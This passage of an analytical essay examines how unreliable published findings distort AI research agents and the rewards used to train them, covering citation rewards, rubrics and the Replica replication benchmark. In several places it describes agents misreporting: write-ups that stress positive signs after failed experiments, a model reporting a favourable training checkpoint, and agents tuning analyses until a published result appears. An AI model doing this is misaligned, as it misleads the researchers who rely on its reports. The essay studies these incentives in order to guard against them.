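| Selective reporting helps only false claims | 50% | 30% | 66% |
| Selective reporting helps true claims too | 80% | 30% | 89% |

The last row is included because the 66% is somewhat pessimistic. A team that tries many analyses is also more likely to detect a real effect, so a positive result keeps more of its value as evidence.

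Unpublished studies have a separate effect. If the false-positive rate really is 2.5%, each null result multiplies the odds by 0.5 / 0.975, or about 0.51. Ten unpublished null results would lower the trusting reader's 99.97% to 81%, and 13 would lower it to 37%, not far above the starting point. An agent can't make this correction from the published papers alone.

Findings that only just reach significance also seem less likely to replicate than stronger ones. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) estimates that in experimental economics a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has about a 25% chance of replicating, and one with a p-value of 0.01 a 40% chance. These aren't the chances that the findings are true, because even if the original study had measured the effect exactly right, a replication of the same size would reach significance only half the time when p was 0.05.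 Still, an agent that treats every significant result as equally strong evidence will be too confident about the marginal ones.

### Chauhan's null result gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to put a number on how much more successful a literature looks than it is. The "null result gap" is

Δ = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share of published hypotheses that are true or replicate.

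For psychology, Chauhan assumes that papers present 92% of hypotheses as successful, subtracts the 36% that replicated in the 2015 project, and gets 0.56. The estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. Chauhan presents all three as order-of-magnitude estimates and doesn't show the subtraction for the last two. The drug-discovery estimate rests partly on an error. Chauhan says Amgen reproduced 11 of 53 landmark studies, but the company reported 11%, or 6 of 53.

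Chauhan then argues that an AI research agent widens the gap in three stages. A search phrased as a hypothesis tends to match abstracts that support it, and authors often leave negative findings out of their abstracts. The language model turns the retrieved material into a tidier, more confident account. An automated judge then favors fluent, novel claims when selecting ideas for the next round. Chauhan assigns each stage a multiplier, 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for generation and 1.2 for evaluation, and multiplies them to get an "amplification index" of 2.18.

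Each stage is plausible, but the 2.18 comes from multipliers that Chauhan chose by loose analogy with other research, not from measurement. The 1.4 for retrieval is based on a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published. That difference is the publication filter, which Δ already includes, so the calculation partly counts it twice. The 1.2 for evaluation is based on language models' tendency to prefer the first or the longer of two answers, which has no obvious connection with positive findings. Chauhan acknowledges that the multipliers are rough and probably not independent, and shows that smaller ones (1.2, 1.15 and 1.1) still give 1.52. But because the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, the index can't fall below 1, even for an agent that searches for failed replications and corrects the bias.

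Chauhan also defines the index in two ways, once as the product of the three multipliers (2.18) and once as that product times the psychology gap of 0.56 (1.22). A gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, and Chauhan explains the 1.22 as a sign of a "saturated regime", an interpretation that is hard to test. A trainer can't use either number to calculate what an agent will believe.

A more basic problem is that the gap treats a finding that failed to replicate as false. Replacing the 36% with the truth shares estimated earlier for the same psychology project, 0.38 to 0.50, reduces the gap to between 0.42 and 0.54. If "true" means only that the reported direction was right, which one estimate puts at 68%, the gap is 0.24. The literature still looks better than it is, but how much better depends heavily on what the agent has to get right.

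### Do models expect too many positive results?

The most direct test would be to have models predict study outcomes and compare the predictions with the actual results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes but does not run such a test on 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, with the results hidden from the models. It predicts that models will overrate the trials that failed.

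Bao and colleagues took the research puzzles from 121,640 preprints and asked 26 models to propose hypotheses. They counted how often the models proposed that an expected effect would be absent, for example that changing people's social media feeds for six months would leave their hostility to the other party unchanged. The human authors had proposed such a hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, and nearly all the models did so in less than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed that an effect would be absent, none of the models did.

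Models may propose few null hypotheses because of the publication filter, or because later training rewards agreeable answers. The second explanation looks weaker, because models without that later training didn't consistently propose more of them. However, the researchers knew things about their projects that the models didn't, and a model can propose few null hypotheses without assigning them low probabilities.

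In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results on related genes, drugs or traits and asked for the probability that a new biological hypothesis would be supported. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three times out of four. But their probabilities were too low overall, the opposite of a positive tilt, and their Brier scores were no better than if they had always answered 50%.

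This doesn't rule out a bias towards believing journal claims. The models saw short experimental readouts rather than papers written to support a conclusion, and the researchers balanced the test so that exactly half the hypotheses were supported. In an ordinary screen, most drugs don't affect most genes, so a low starting estimate may be sensible outside the test.

In the same experiment, every model changed its estimate too much in response to new evidence, which matters more for retrieval. The worst was Qwen3, a small model, answering without written reasoning. Its shifts in log-odds were about eight times as large as the outcomes justified. If such a model moved from 30% to 81% after reading one result, the outcomes would justify a move to only about 37%. The frontier models overreacted less. An agent that overreacts will be too confident after a run of positive abstracts, and will swing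 too far the other way if it finds a failed replication.

### Lost caveats and lenient judges

Measurements of how models summarise papers support Chauhan's generation stage better than the 1.3 figure does. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It looked for conclusions broader than the study warranted, as when "the programme raised scores among these 76 pupils" becomes "the programme raises scores". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did this in 26% to 73% of cases, and most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

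In a direct comparison with human-written summaries, the models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalisation. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference when overgeneralisation is common. For example, if people overgeneralised in 20% of summaries, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean the models did so in 55%, less than three times as often.

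Some of the caution is lost before the model writes anything, because abstracts are short and leave out many qualifications. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields a language model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study covered only one model and a few journals from one publisher, but it bears directly on agents that work from abstracts, such as OpenScientist.

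Models may also read sweeping claims more generously than people do. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated scientific conclusions higher than laypeople or scientists did. The higher ratings aren't necessarily errors, since one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, often justified its ratings by citing related findings or an established consensus.

Some of the optimism has sources other than the literature. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to have agents do research on their own. When experiments had clearly failed, the agents' write-ups still emphasised the few positive signs, partly because the agents worked from their own earlier report files instead of the raw logs. The researchers blame training that rewards agreeable answers, though four attempts are too few to establish the cause. If they are right, adding null results to the training text wouldn't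 fix the problem.

Chauhan's evaluation stage also has some support. When Bao and colleagues had models score hypotheses that scientists had rated, the models gave nearly everything a score in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists scored weak ideas harshly. The correlation between the two sets of ratings never exceeded 0.35. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely widened the spread of their scores.

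A different question can produce the opposite bias. In a side test for *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models whether published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods. They answered yes for 58% to nearly 100% of the articles that got a usable answer, depending on the journal and the model. Thelwall checked 30 of these claims by hand and found only two plausible serious errors, both too complex to be sure about. Depending on how the prompt is worded, a trainer can get approval of almost every paper or objections to almost every paper, and neither helps separate strong papers from weak ones.

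### Which retracted articles models recognise

Thelwall's main experiment tested whether models could identify articles that a journal had retracted. It used 161 retracted articles that had attracted unusual attention on social media and elsewhere. All were retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models had no internet access and received only each article's title and abstract.

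Of the 161 retractions, GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). All three recognised the same 14, when chance would have produced less than one, so the correct answers reflect something the models had learned. All three models missed 125. The explanations were often wrong even when the verdict was right. Gemma 3 correctly reported that a famous superconductivity paper had been retracted, but gave the reason as fabricated data, which the journal's notice didn't mention.

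When Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 articles that hadn't been retracted, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only about 0.1% of usable answers. These were ordinary articles from eight journals of a single publisher, so the result doesn't show how often a model would wrongly report a retraction of a sound paper that had attracted a lot of public criticism.

The low recognition rates may be partly due to the prompt. Models often replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction, which suggests they had checked only the abstract they were given. Larger models might also do better. But a trainer has little reason to rely on a model's memory, because an agent with internet access can check a retraction database.

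Chauhan proposes scoring agents on the share of papers they cite in support of a claim that are retracted and cited without a warning. Retractions are rare, so an agent that cites widely would lose only about 0.002 points out of 1, and the score is informative only on disputed or fraud-prone topics. It also wouldn't catch papers that are wrong but haven't been retracted, which are far more common.

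### Ego depletion

Chauhan uses ego depletion as an example of how the literature can mislead an agent. Ego depletion is the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. An agent looking for ways to improve self-control finds many positive experiments and misses the failed replications. It proposes an intervention based on the effect, and an automated judge approves the proposal because it is well cited, so the system can go wrong even if no component invents anything.

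Chauhan calls the ego-depletion hypothesis "known-falsified" and cites a replication from 2016. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource*, 24 laboratories with more than 2,100 participants failed to reproduce the effect. A second project, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found no significant difference (0.06 standard deviations).

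By the time Chauhan's paper appeared, though, a third project had found the effect. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had 2,078 people in 14 samples work on a demanding attention task for 30 to 40 minutes, instead of the usual 5 to 10. Their performance on the next task was worse by 0.31 to 0.35 standard deviations, and the effect barely varied between samples.

Psychologists disagree about what this means. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister defends the theory he helped create as one of the best-replicated in social psychology. He argues that the failed projects never tired people out enough to test it, and that luck alone would not produce hundreds of positive findings and almost none in the opposite direction.

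He is right that luck alone is an unlikely explanation, because at a false-positive rate of 2.5%, a thousand positive studies of a nonexistent effect would take about 40,000 attempts. But at the 30% rate in the illustration above, they would take about 3,300, and few reversed results would appear because researchers pick the analyses that favour their prediction. We should therefore expect a one-sided literature from selective reporting as well as from a real effect.

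Inzlicht's *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* gives the more convincing reading of the new result. Inzlicht, whose own laboratory had failed to find ego depletion, accepts the result but considers it ordinary mental fatigue. It doesn't validate the more than one thousand older studies, because most of them relied on a few minutes of effort, and each of their claims would need retesting.

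The most defensible current view of ego depletion is that brief tasks have little or no effect and long, demanding ones have a moderate effect. A trainer can't represent that view if findings are recorded as simply true or false, as in Chauhan's gap. An agent that has learned "ego depletion is real" will trust many weak studies, and one that has learned "ego depletion is false" will wrongly predict that 40 minutes of hard concentration makes no difference.

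### When the corrections are in the training text too

Failed replications also get written about. Failed attempts to replicate ego depletion have appeared in journals, blogs and at least one undergraduate textbook, so a broad mix of training text probably includes many accounts of them.

The myth experiment supports this objection. The models endorsed 8% to 24% of the myths, compared with 43% to 63% among people in earlier studies. Koopman and Zuccon also had a model explain why each statement was a myth, then supplied that explanation with the question. Three of the four models then endorsed none of the myths, and GPT-4o endorsed 8%. The model that wrote the explanations therefore already had the information needed to reject the myths.

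The experiment has weaknesses. Its answer key marks all 50 statements as false, including debatable ones such as the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatise people. No one outside the companies can check whether the models did well because their training text debunked the myths more often than it endorsed them. More importantly, the myths come from a well-known book written to refute them, and few research findings get that much attention.

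Models may miss a retraction even when the article attracted a lot of attention. They missed more than 80% of the retracted articles in Thelwall's test, all of which were famous. The form of the question may partly explain why models do better on myths. A myth question states the claim, and refutations repeat it. To recognise a retraction, a model has to connect a particular title and abstract with an event that other documents may describe in different words.

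New positive papers can also outnumber the corrections. The essay *nothing ever dies it merely becomes* points out that studies of ego depletion keep appearing. It also counts over a thousand papers on growth mindset, another disputed idea in psychology, in the first three months of 2026. Papers written with AI may add to the total.

For most findings, there is no correction for a model to learn. The four large replication projects together retested about 330 papers and experiments, and other teams have repeated many more, but the Olmo 3 training mix alone contains about 84 million academic documents. When nobody has retested a claim, a model can only rely on general knowledge about how often claims of that kind hold up and how sample size, marginal p-values and weak designs affect reliability. The training text contains that knowledge, since researchers have written a great deal about unreliable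 findings, but it is difficult to get a model to apply it to the paper it is reading.

The easiest remedy is to tell the model the base rate. When Igoe and colleagues instructed models to start from a probability of 50%, the correct base rate for their test, the models stated somewhat more accurate probabilities but got worse at ranking supported hypotheses above unsupported ones.

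## Rewards taken from papers and how often they are wrong

An error in a reward can affect every later answer a model gives, because the reward changes the model's parameters, whereas a prompt that states the base rate affects only the current answer. Recent projects have taken rewards from papers by turning a paper's approach into a marking scheme, by treating citations as a sign of quality, and by asking an agent to reproduce a result. A wrong paper affects training differently under each method.

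### Rubrics extracted from papers

A rubric is a list of requirements that a grader checks one by one. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model to write research plans. A language model read each paper and picked out up to three ideas that the paper introduced. For each idea, it wrote a research goal, 15 requirements that a good plan should meet, and a summary of the paper's own solution. Another model cut each list to ten requirements and kept the best goal from each paper, along with its requirements and summary. This produced 6,872 training goals from machine learning papers accepted at two leading conferences. Goel and colleagues built similar collections from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

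During training, the model received only the goal and wrote eight plans. A frozen copy of the model, with access to the rubric and the summary, graded them. It also checked each plan against seven general guidelines, such as whether the plan is specific, well justified and free of overlooked flaws. A requirement counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of the guidelines. The reward was the share of requirements met, so a plan that met seven out of ten earned 0.7. A plan of more than 750 words lost one point.

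For 100 goals, twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the model's plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the plans from before training. They rated 84% of the extracted requirements as necessary for a good plan. The 2026 conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals. But the experts found the plans from after training less feasible than those from before, and nobody carried out any of the plans.

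After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising, but those from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, no longer rose with them. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the weaker grader's scores, so Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100.

A wrong result in the source paper does little direct harm here, because Goel and colleagues told the extracting model to leave out specific outcomes that nobody could have predicted. A rubric made from the invented study of 76 pupils wouldn't reward a plan for predicting r = 0.25. It would probably reward random assignment and a comparison of test scores, which are good practice whether or not the programme works.

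Weak methods can still get into the rubric. The invented study would have needed about 780 pupils to detect an effect of realistic size, but a model listing the essential features of a 76-pupil study is unlikely to include a sample ten times as large. A rubric taken from an older ego-depletion experiment might require a self-control task of five to ten minutes. A plan with a 40-minute task could then lose a point, even though it is long tasks that have since produced an effect.

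An example from the machine-learning data shows how closely a rubric can follow its source paper. The goal is to improve the documentation that language models use when they operate software tools. One rubric item requires the plan to use trial and error to imitate how people learn to use tools, which is not part of the goal. If this approach worked less well than the paper reported, plans that used it would still be rewarded over plans that used alternatives.

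The general guidelines reduce this dependence because they don't come from the paper. In an experiment with a smaller model, training with both the rubrics and the guidelines raised the share of requirements met from 12% to 30%, as judged by Claude 4 Sonnet. Training with only the guidelines raised it to 21%, and training with only the rubrics raised it to 20%. A trainer who doubts a literature could rely more on general guidelines for good design and still get part of the benefit.

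### Preference for highly cited papers

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) takes its reward from citations. The paper forms 720,341 pairs from a set of 2.1 million preprints. The two preprints in each pair come from the same field and period, but one has considerably more citations. A model called Scientific Judge reads both titles and abstracts and predicts which preprint has more citations. It gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training raised the larger version's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs, and it scored 83.1% on papers published after the training period.

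Scientific Judge then supplied the reward for training another model, Scientific Thinker, which proposes a follow-up to a given paper. For each paper, Scientific Thinker wrote several ideas, and Scientific Judge compared each pair. The reward was the share of comparisons an idea won, so one that beat five of seven rivals earned 0.71. Three other language models then compared the trained model's ideas with the untrained version's, and the majority chose the trained model's 81.5% of the time.

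Most of that improvement doesn't depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues used a judge that had not been trained on citations, the resulting model still won 73.0% of its comparisons. They acknowledge that citations are an imperfect signal and that nobody has tested the proposed ideas in experiments.

The reward stays the same if one of the papers in a pair is wrong, so a false finding with 500 citations beats a true one with 50. Without further training, Scientific Judge also predicted which of two papers had received more online attention (86.3% accuracy) and which had received better peer-review scores (88.5%). It has therefore learned something general about how people receive papers, but citations, online attention and review scores don't measure whether a finding held up. The reward could still favour true findings indirectly if researchers cited them more.

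### Citations of findings that failed to replicate

The best-known evidence on citations and replication comes from *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021), which examined 80 papers from three replication projects covering psychology, economics, and social science published in *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 additional citations per year. The estimated gap was largest for papers in *Nature* and *Science*.

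The citation gap between failed and replicated papers didn't close after the replication results came out. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read later citations of the failed papers and found that only 12% mentioned the failure. Experts had bet on the outcomes before the replications, and the papers they considered less likely to replicate had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, though they can't test this with their data.

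Carol Ting objects in the blog post *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024) that the analysis seems to treat every replication with a p-value above 0.05 as proof that the original finding was a false positive. This is a good reason not to call the highly cited papers false, but a weaker reason to doubt the citation gap, because misclassifying some papers at random would usually make a real difference look smaller.

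*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) analysed 190 replications from eight collections, of which 80 succeeded. The data favoured no relation between citations and replication by about 13 to 1, though the estimate leaned slightly towards more successes among highly cited papers. The modelling study *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also concludes that citations don't predict replicability in psychology.

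The samples differ in ways that might explain part of the disagreement. Dougherty and Horne included projects in which the replicators chose which papers to repeat, while Serra-Garcia and Gneezy excluded them because that choice could distort the comparison. Dougherty and Horne also found weak evidence that papers in journals with a high impact factor (how often a journal's recent articles are cited) replicated less often. This would fit a gap that is largest in *Nature* and *Science*.

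The larger sample makes it hard to maintain that highly cited findings are generally less reliable, but neither study found the clear positive relation that a citation reward would need. If citations and truth are unrelated, a judge that relies on citations to choose between a true finding and a false one will be right about half the time. Youden's *J*, the rate at which a verifier rewards correct answers minus the rate at which it rewards wrong ones, would be about zero, or negative if Serra-Garcia and Gneezy are right.

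Citations fall only slightly after a failed replication. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that failed to replicate and compared their citations with the number expected if they hadn't failed. The average fell from 24.1 to 20.8 a year, or 14%, and the decline grew over time. Other developments, such as new criticism of a field's methods, could have caused some of the decline. Some of the remaining citations are critical, so approving citations probably fell further. Still, Tong and colleagues used pairs of papers with large differences in citations, so a 14% drop would rarely change which paper had more.

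All of this evidence comes from the social sciences, mostly psychology, while the citation pairs come mainly from computer science, mathematics and physics. Researchers in computing often cite a method because they have used it, and they tend to abandon methods that don't work. Citations may therefore be a better sign of reliability in computing, but someone would have to check.

A high citation count isn't evidence that anyone has repeated a study. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited clinical studies and found a suitable replication for only 24.

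### Replicating a published figure

A more demanding approach is to reward an agent for repeating a study. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday on tasks from Replica, a collection of 310 tasks based on 100 well-known papers. The 242 training tasks come from machine learning papers, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences. In each task, Faraday receives a paper with one results figure blacked out and has an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to run the experiment and redraw the figure. Many of the original experiments were far larger, so the instructions allow a faithful smaller version. Faraday, a fairly small model, plans the research and delegates the programming to a much larger one.

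Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so the rubric focuses on the paper's claim instead of exact values. A judge built on GPT-5.5 then examines the agent's code, log and figure, along with the original figure, and can rerun parts of the work. It gives five scores from 0 to 1, and the reward is their average.

| Score | What it measures | Effect of a wrong result in the paper |
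|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | How closely the new figure matches the original | An accurate figure may lose points |
| Claim reproduction | How well the results support the paper's claim | An accurate result may lose points |
| Implementation fidelity | Whether the experiment tests what the paper describes | Little or none |
| Experimental effort | Whether the agent makes good use of its time and computing power | Can reward a search for the published result |
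| Scientific integrity | Whether the agent follows its instructions and doesn't cheat | None intended |

Replica therefore rewards both sound method and agreement with the paper, and 40% of the reward depends directly on agreement. This is mostly agreement with the paper's claim and overall trend, which the agent's instructions rank above matching individual data points.

An agent that openly reports results that disagree with the paper can sometimes still score well. One published rubric covers the claim that certain extra connections help an LSTM, an older type of neural network, learn precise timing. An agent gets 0 for claim reproduction if its figure shows the LSTM doing just as well without those connections and the agent doesn't acknowledge the contradiction. It can get full marks if its results differ because of the smaller scale and it clearly says so. The rubric doesn't include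 an example score for an agent that runs the experiment well and concludes that the paper is wrong.

The effort score depends on the published result more than its name suggests. In a rubric on how language models forget facts, signs of good effort include adjusting the learning rate or the number of training steps so that the expected pattern shows up. This is ordinary troubleshooting if the published pattern is real, but if it isn't, the agent earns credit for adjusting the experiment until a false result appears.

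Falck and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 write better instructions for a competing agent over 24 rounds, using the judge's feedback. The final instructions forbid choosing random seeds or stopping points after seeing the results, and advise that "an honest miss scores far better than a manufactured match". But they also say that if the agent's experimental conditions show no difference where the paper reports one, the agent's setup is wrong and needs fixing, which is good advice only when the paper is right.

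Suppose a paper's claim is false and an agent honestly finds no effect. It might get 1 for implementation, effort and integrity, and 0.5 for each of the two agreement scores, averaging 0.8. Another agent adjusts the experiment until the effect appears, and averages 1.0 if the judge doesn't notice. If the judge does notice and lowers integrity to 0 and implementation to 0.5, the average falls to 0.7. With these assumed scores, the dishonest agent scores higher on average unless the judge detects the adjustment at least two-thirds of the time.

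After training, Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. On the training tasks, it led in effort, claim reproduction and visual fidelity, and roughly matched Claude on implementation and integrity. Human experts partly agreed with the judge, ranking Faraday first in 29 of 41 comparisons where the judge had strongly favoured it.

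The judge's access to the whole log seems to discourage some shortcuts. On another LSTM task, the network at first failed to learn. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered it towards the desired behaviour and then reported results from a favourable point in training. Faraday stopped its programming agent from building the solution by hand and found a way to train the network properly.

Falck and colleagues recognise that some published results won't replicate, but they think choosing well-regarded, highly cited papers has largely avoided the problem so far. That is plausible for famous machine-learning methods that thousands of people have used, but the evidence from psychology gives no reason to expect the same protection elsewhere. The protection would also weaken as the collection grew. The three largest machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 tasks a year, and Falck and colleagues write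 that training at that scale would need judges that can detect when a result doesn't replicate.

Such judges would be hard to build, because a failed replication doesn't show that the paper is wrong. Falck and colleagues are confident in several results that Faraday failed to reproduce. A judge would reward incompetence if it accepted every failure as a refutation, and agreement with false papers if it accepted none.

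Replica contains a possible test of this problem. For ten of the papers, Falck and colleagues made a version with a different claim, usually the reverse of the original, and rewrote the figure, caption and text to match. One version says that a correction step in the widely used Adam training method is unnecessary, whereas the original paper found that it mattered. If the original findings are right, most of the reversed papers are wrong, and a good agent should contradict them. Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 altered tasks, ten of which kept the original claim but changed the data. Falck and colleagues present this as weak evidence of innovation and caution that they hadn't validated the judge on such tasks. But a total score doesn't show whether an agent earned its points by contradicting a false claim or by reproducing it. The claim scores and the agents' write-ups for the reversed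 papers would help show which.

### An answer key built from 1,000 claims

A trainer can also turn abstracts into yes-or-no questions about whether published claims are true, which is more direct than any of these schemes. The trainer can then estimate how often the answer key will be wrong.

In this example, 896 of 1,000 published claims report an effect and 104 report none, in line with SCORE's finding that 89.6% of results were statistically significant. The example assumes that 55% of the positive claims are true, which is near the lower end of the range estimated earlier, and that 20% of the null results miss a real effect.

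| | Key says "effect" | Key says "no effect" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is an effect | 493 | 21 | 514 |
| There is no effect | 403 | 83 | 486 |
| Total | 896 | 104 | 1,000 |

The key rewards the answer "yes" in 493 of the 514 cases with an effect, a true-positive rate of 0.96, and in 403 of the 486 cases without one, a false-positive rate of 0.83. The difference between these rates, *J*, is about 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect key and 0 a key unrelated to the truth.

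The key is right about 576 of the 1,000 claims. Its *J* is low because its answer is nearly always "yes", whether or not there is an effect. An agent that answered "yes" to everything would earn an average reward of 0.90, while one that knew the truth about every claim would earn 0.58, so training on this key would favour the agent that ignores the evidence.

More optimistic assumptions raise *J* only a little, to 0.20 if 69% of the positive claims are true. *J* falls to 0.07 for a literature like the psychology covered by the 2015 project, where 38% of positive claims are true.

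Balancing the questions helps more. Suppose the trainer keeps all 104 null results and a random 104 of the positive ones. The true-positive rate falls to 0.73, but the false-positive rate falls much further, to 0.36, and *J* rises to 0.37. Always answering "yes" now earns 0.50, while knowing the truth earns 0.68, so the agent can no longer do best by ignoring the question. The trainer has to discard almost four-fifths of the questions, though, and 45% of the remaining positive answers are still wrong. How much faster or better a model learns with a higher *J* is a question for reinforcement learning theory.

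### Paying an agent to match the paper

An agent that analyses data can also earn a bad reward by trying analyses until one agrees with the paper. In this example, the agent receives new data on a published positive claim and gets a reward of 1 if it reports a significant effect in the same direction. As before, 55% of the claims are true. A single analysis has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and, when there is no effect, a 2.5% chance of finding a significant one in the published direction.

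An honest agent chooses one reasonable analysis and reports whatever it finds. Its average reward is

0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.025 = 0.45.

Another agent tries ten analyses and reports the most favourable. It might change which pupils to exclude, which test to use as the outcome or which background variables to adjust for. If the ten results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be almost 100% for a true claim and 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%, for a false one. The average reward would be

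0.55 × 1.00 + 0.45 × 0.22 = 0.65.

| | One honest analysis | Best of ten, independent | Best of ten, equivalent to three independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward when the claim is true | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Reward when the claim is false | 0.025 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Average reward | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Training can teach an agent selective reporting, a practice that helped make the literature unreliable, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose half of the agent's attempts at a question use one analysis and half use ten. When the claim is false, about nine out of ten rewards go to the attempts that used ten. Reinforcement learning then makes the agent more likely to run many analyses and report only the best one.

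The trainer might mistake the change for progress, because the agent's agreement with published papers rises and the score doesn't separate real discoveries from false ones. Slightly more than half of the extra reward comes from true claims, where searching finds real effects that a single analysis would have missed.

The gap would be smaller in practice because real analyses of the same data are correlated. Leaving out two unusual pupils usually changes a result only slightly, so if one analysis finds nothing, a similar one probably won't either. The last column of the table assumes that ten correlated analyses give as many chances as three independent ones. Under that assumption, the advantage of searching falls from 0.20 to 0.13.

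How much an agent gains by searching for a result that matches the paper also depends on the data. If the agent uses the paper's original data, the chance pattern behind a false claim is already there, so one honest analysis will often match the paper and searching adds less. The reward is still no better as a guide to the truth, because the agent earns it by finding the same chance pattern again.

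A trainer can remove the incentive to search for an analysis that gives the rewarded result by making the agent choose its analysis before it sees the data and rewarding only that analysis. A judge that reads the full log, as in Replica, can also penalise an agent that hides its other attempts. Neither measure corrects errors in the answer key. When the claim is false, an honest agent reaches the right conclusion 97.5% of the time but earns a reward only in the other 2.5% of cases, when its result wrongly supports the claim.

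### Answer keys for effect sizes

Answer keys for effect sizes have an additional problem, because most of their errors are overestimates. Suppose a trainer takes r = 0.25 from a paper and accepts any answer within 0.05 of it. An agent that answers 0.10, the typical value in SCORE's replications, gets no reward, while one that answers 0.22 gets full reward. Adding more papers doesn't help, since most of their reported effects are also too large.

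The inflation affects true findings too. In the three projects that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy studied, effects that replicated were on average 75% as large as originally reported, while those that failed to replicate were close to zero. A trainer therefore can't correct the key by multiplying every value by the same number. Multiplying by 0.4, the ratio of SCORE's two medians, would turn 0.25 into 0.10. That is too low for a typical finding that replicated (about 0.19) and too high for one with no real effect. Where a large replication exists, the trainer can use its estimate instead. For other papers, it is safer to ask only for the direction of the effect or to accept a wide range that includes much smaller values.

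An agent that learns inflated effect sizes will also plan studies that are too small. If it expects r = 0.25 and aims for 80% power, it will recommend about 125 pupils. If the true correlation is 0.10, that study has about a 20% chance of detecting the effect.

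## What reinforcement learning does with wrong rewards

The answer key built from 1,000 published claims had a Youden's *J* of about 0.13, where a perfect key would have 1. In theory a model can learn even from a signal this weak, and experiments on coding problems partly support this. But both the theory and the most reassuring experiments assume random errors, and errors in published findings mostly aren't random.

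### Why the sign of *J* matters

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how a model's answers to a single question change when the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose the model answers wrongly with probability *p*. The verifier withholds the reward from a share FN of the right answers (the false-negative rate) and gives it to a share FP of the wrong ones (the false-positive rate). A right answer then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP, so the difference is

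*J* = 1 − FN − FP.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, σ. Subtracting the average doesn't change *J*, the difference in expected reward between right and wrong answers, so a right answer's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by about *J*/σ. If two of eight answers are right and the verifier is perfect, this gap is 2.31. If the verifier rejects 20% of right answers and rewards 10% of wrong ones, *J* is 0.7 and the gap falls to about 1.57.

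Training turns this gap into a change in *p*. The change is slow when *p* is near 0 or 1, for two reasons. A group needs both right and wrong answers before there is anything to compare, and a probability near 0 or 1 hardly moves when the model's parameters change a little. Each reason contributes a factor of *p*(1 − *p*), which gives

rate of change of *p* = −η × (*J*/σ) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]²,

where η is the learning rate, the size of each training step. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction:

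- If *J* is above 0, *p* falls towards 0 and wrong answers die out.
- If *J* is 0, right and wrong answers earn the same on average, and *p* only drifts by chance.
- If *J* is below 0, *p* rises towards 1 and wrong answers take over.

The one exception is a model that never gives the right answer. Its *p* stays at 1 even with a perfect verifier, because training has no right answer to reinforce.

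Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as "rate, not fate", meaning that a noisy verifier slows learning but doesn't change the end result. They estimate that training takes roughly twice as long at *J* = 0.5, which is about right early in training but too low later. Solving their equation for a verifier that errs 25% of the time in each direction (*J* = 0.5) shows that cutting wrong answers from 50% to 10% takes 2.4 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and cutting them from 10% to 1% takes nearly six times as long.

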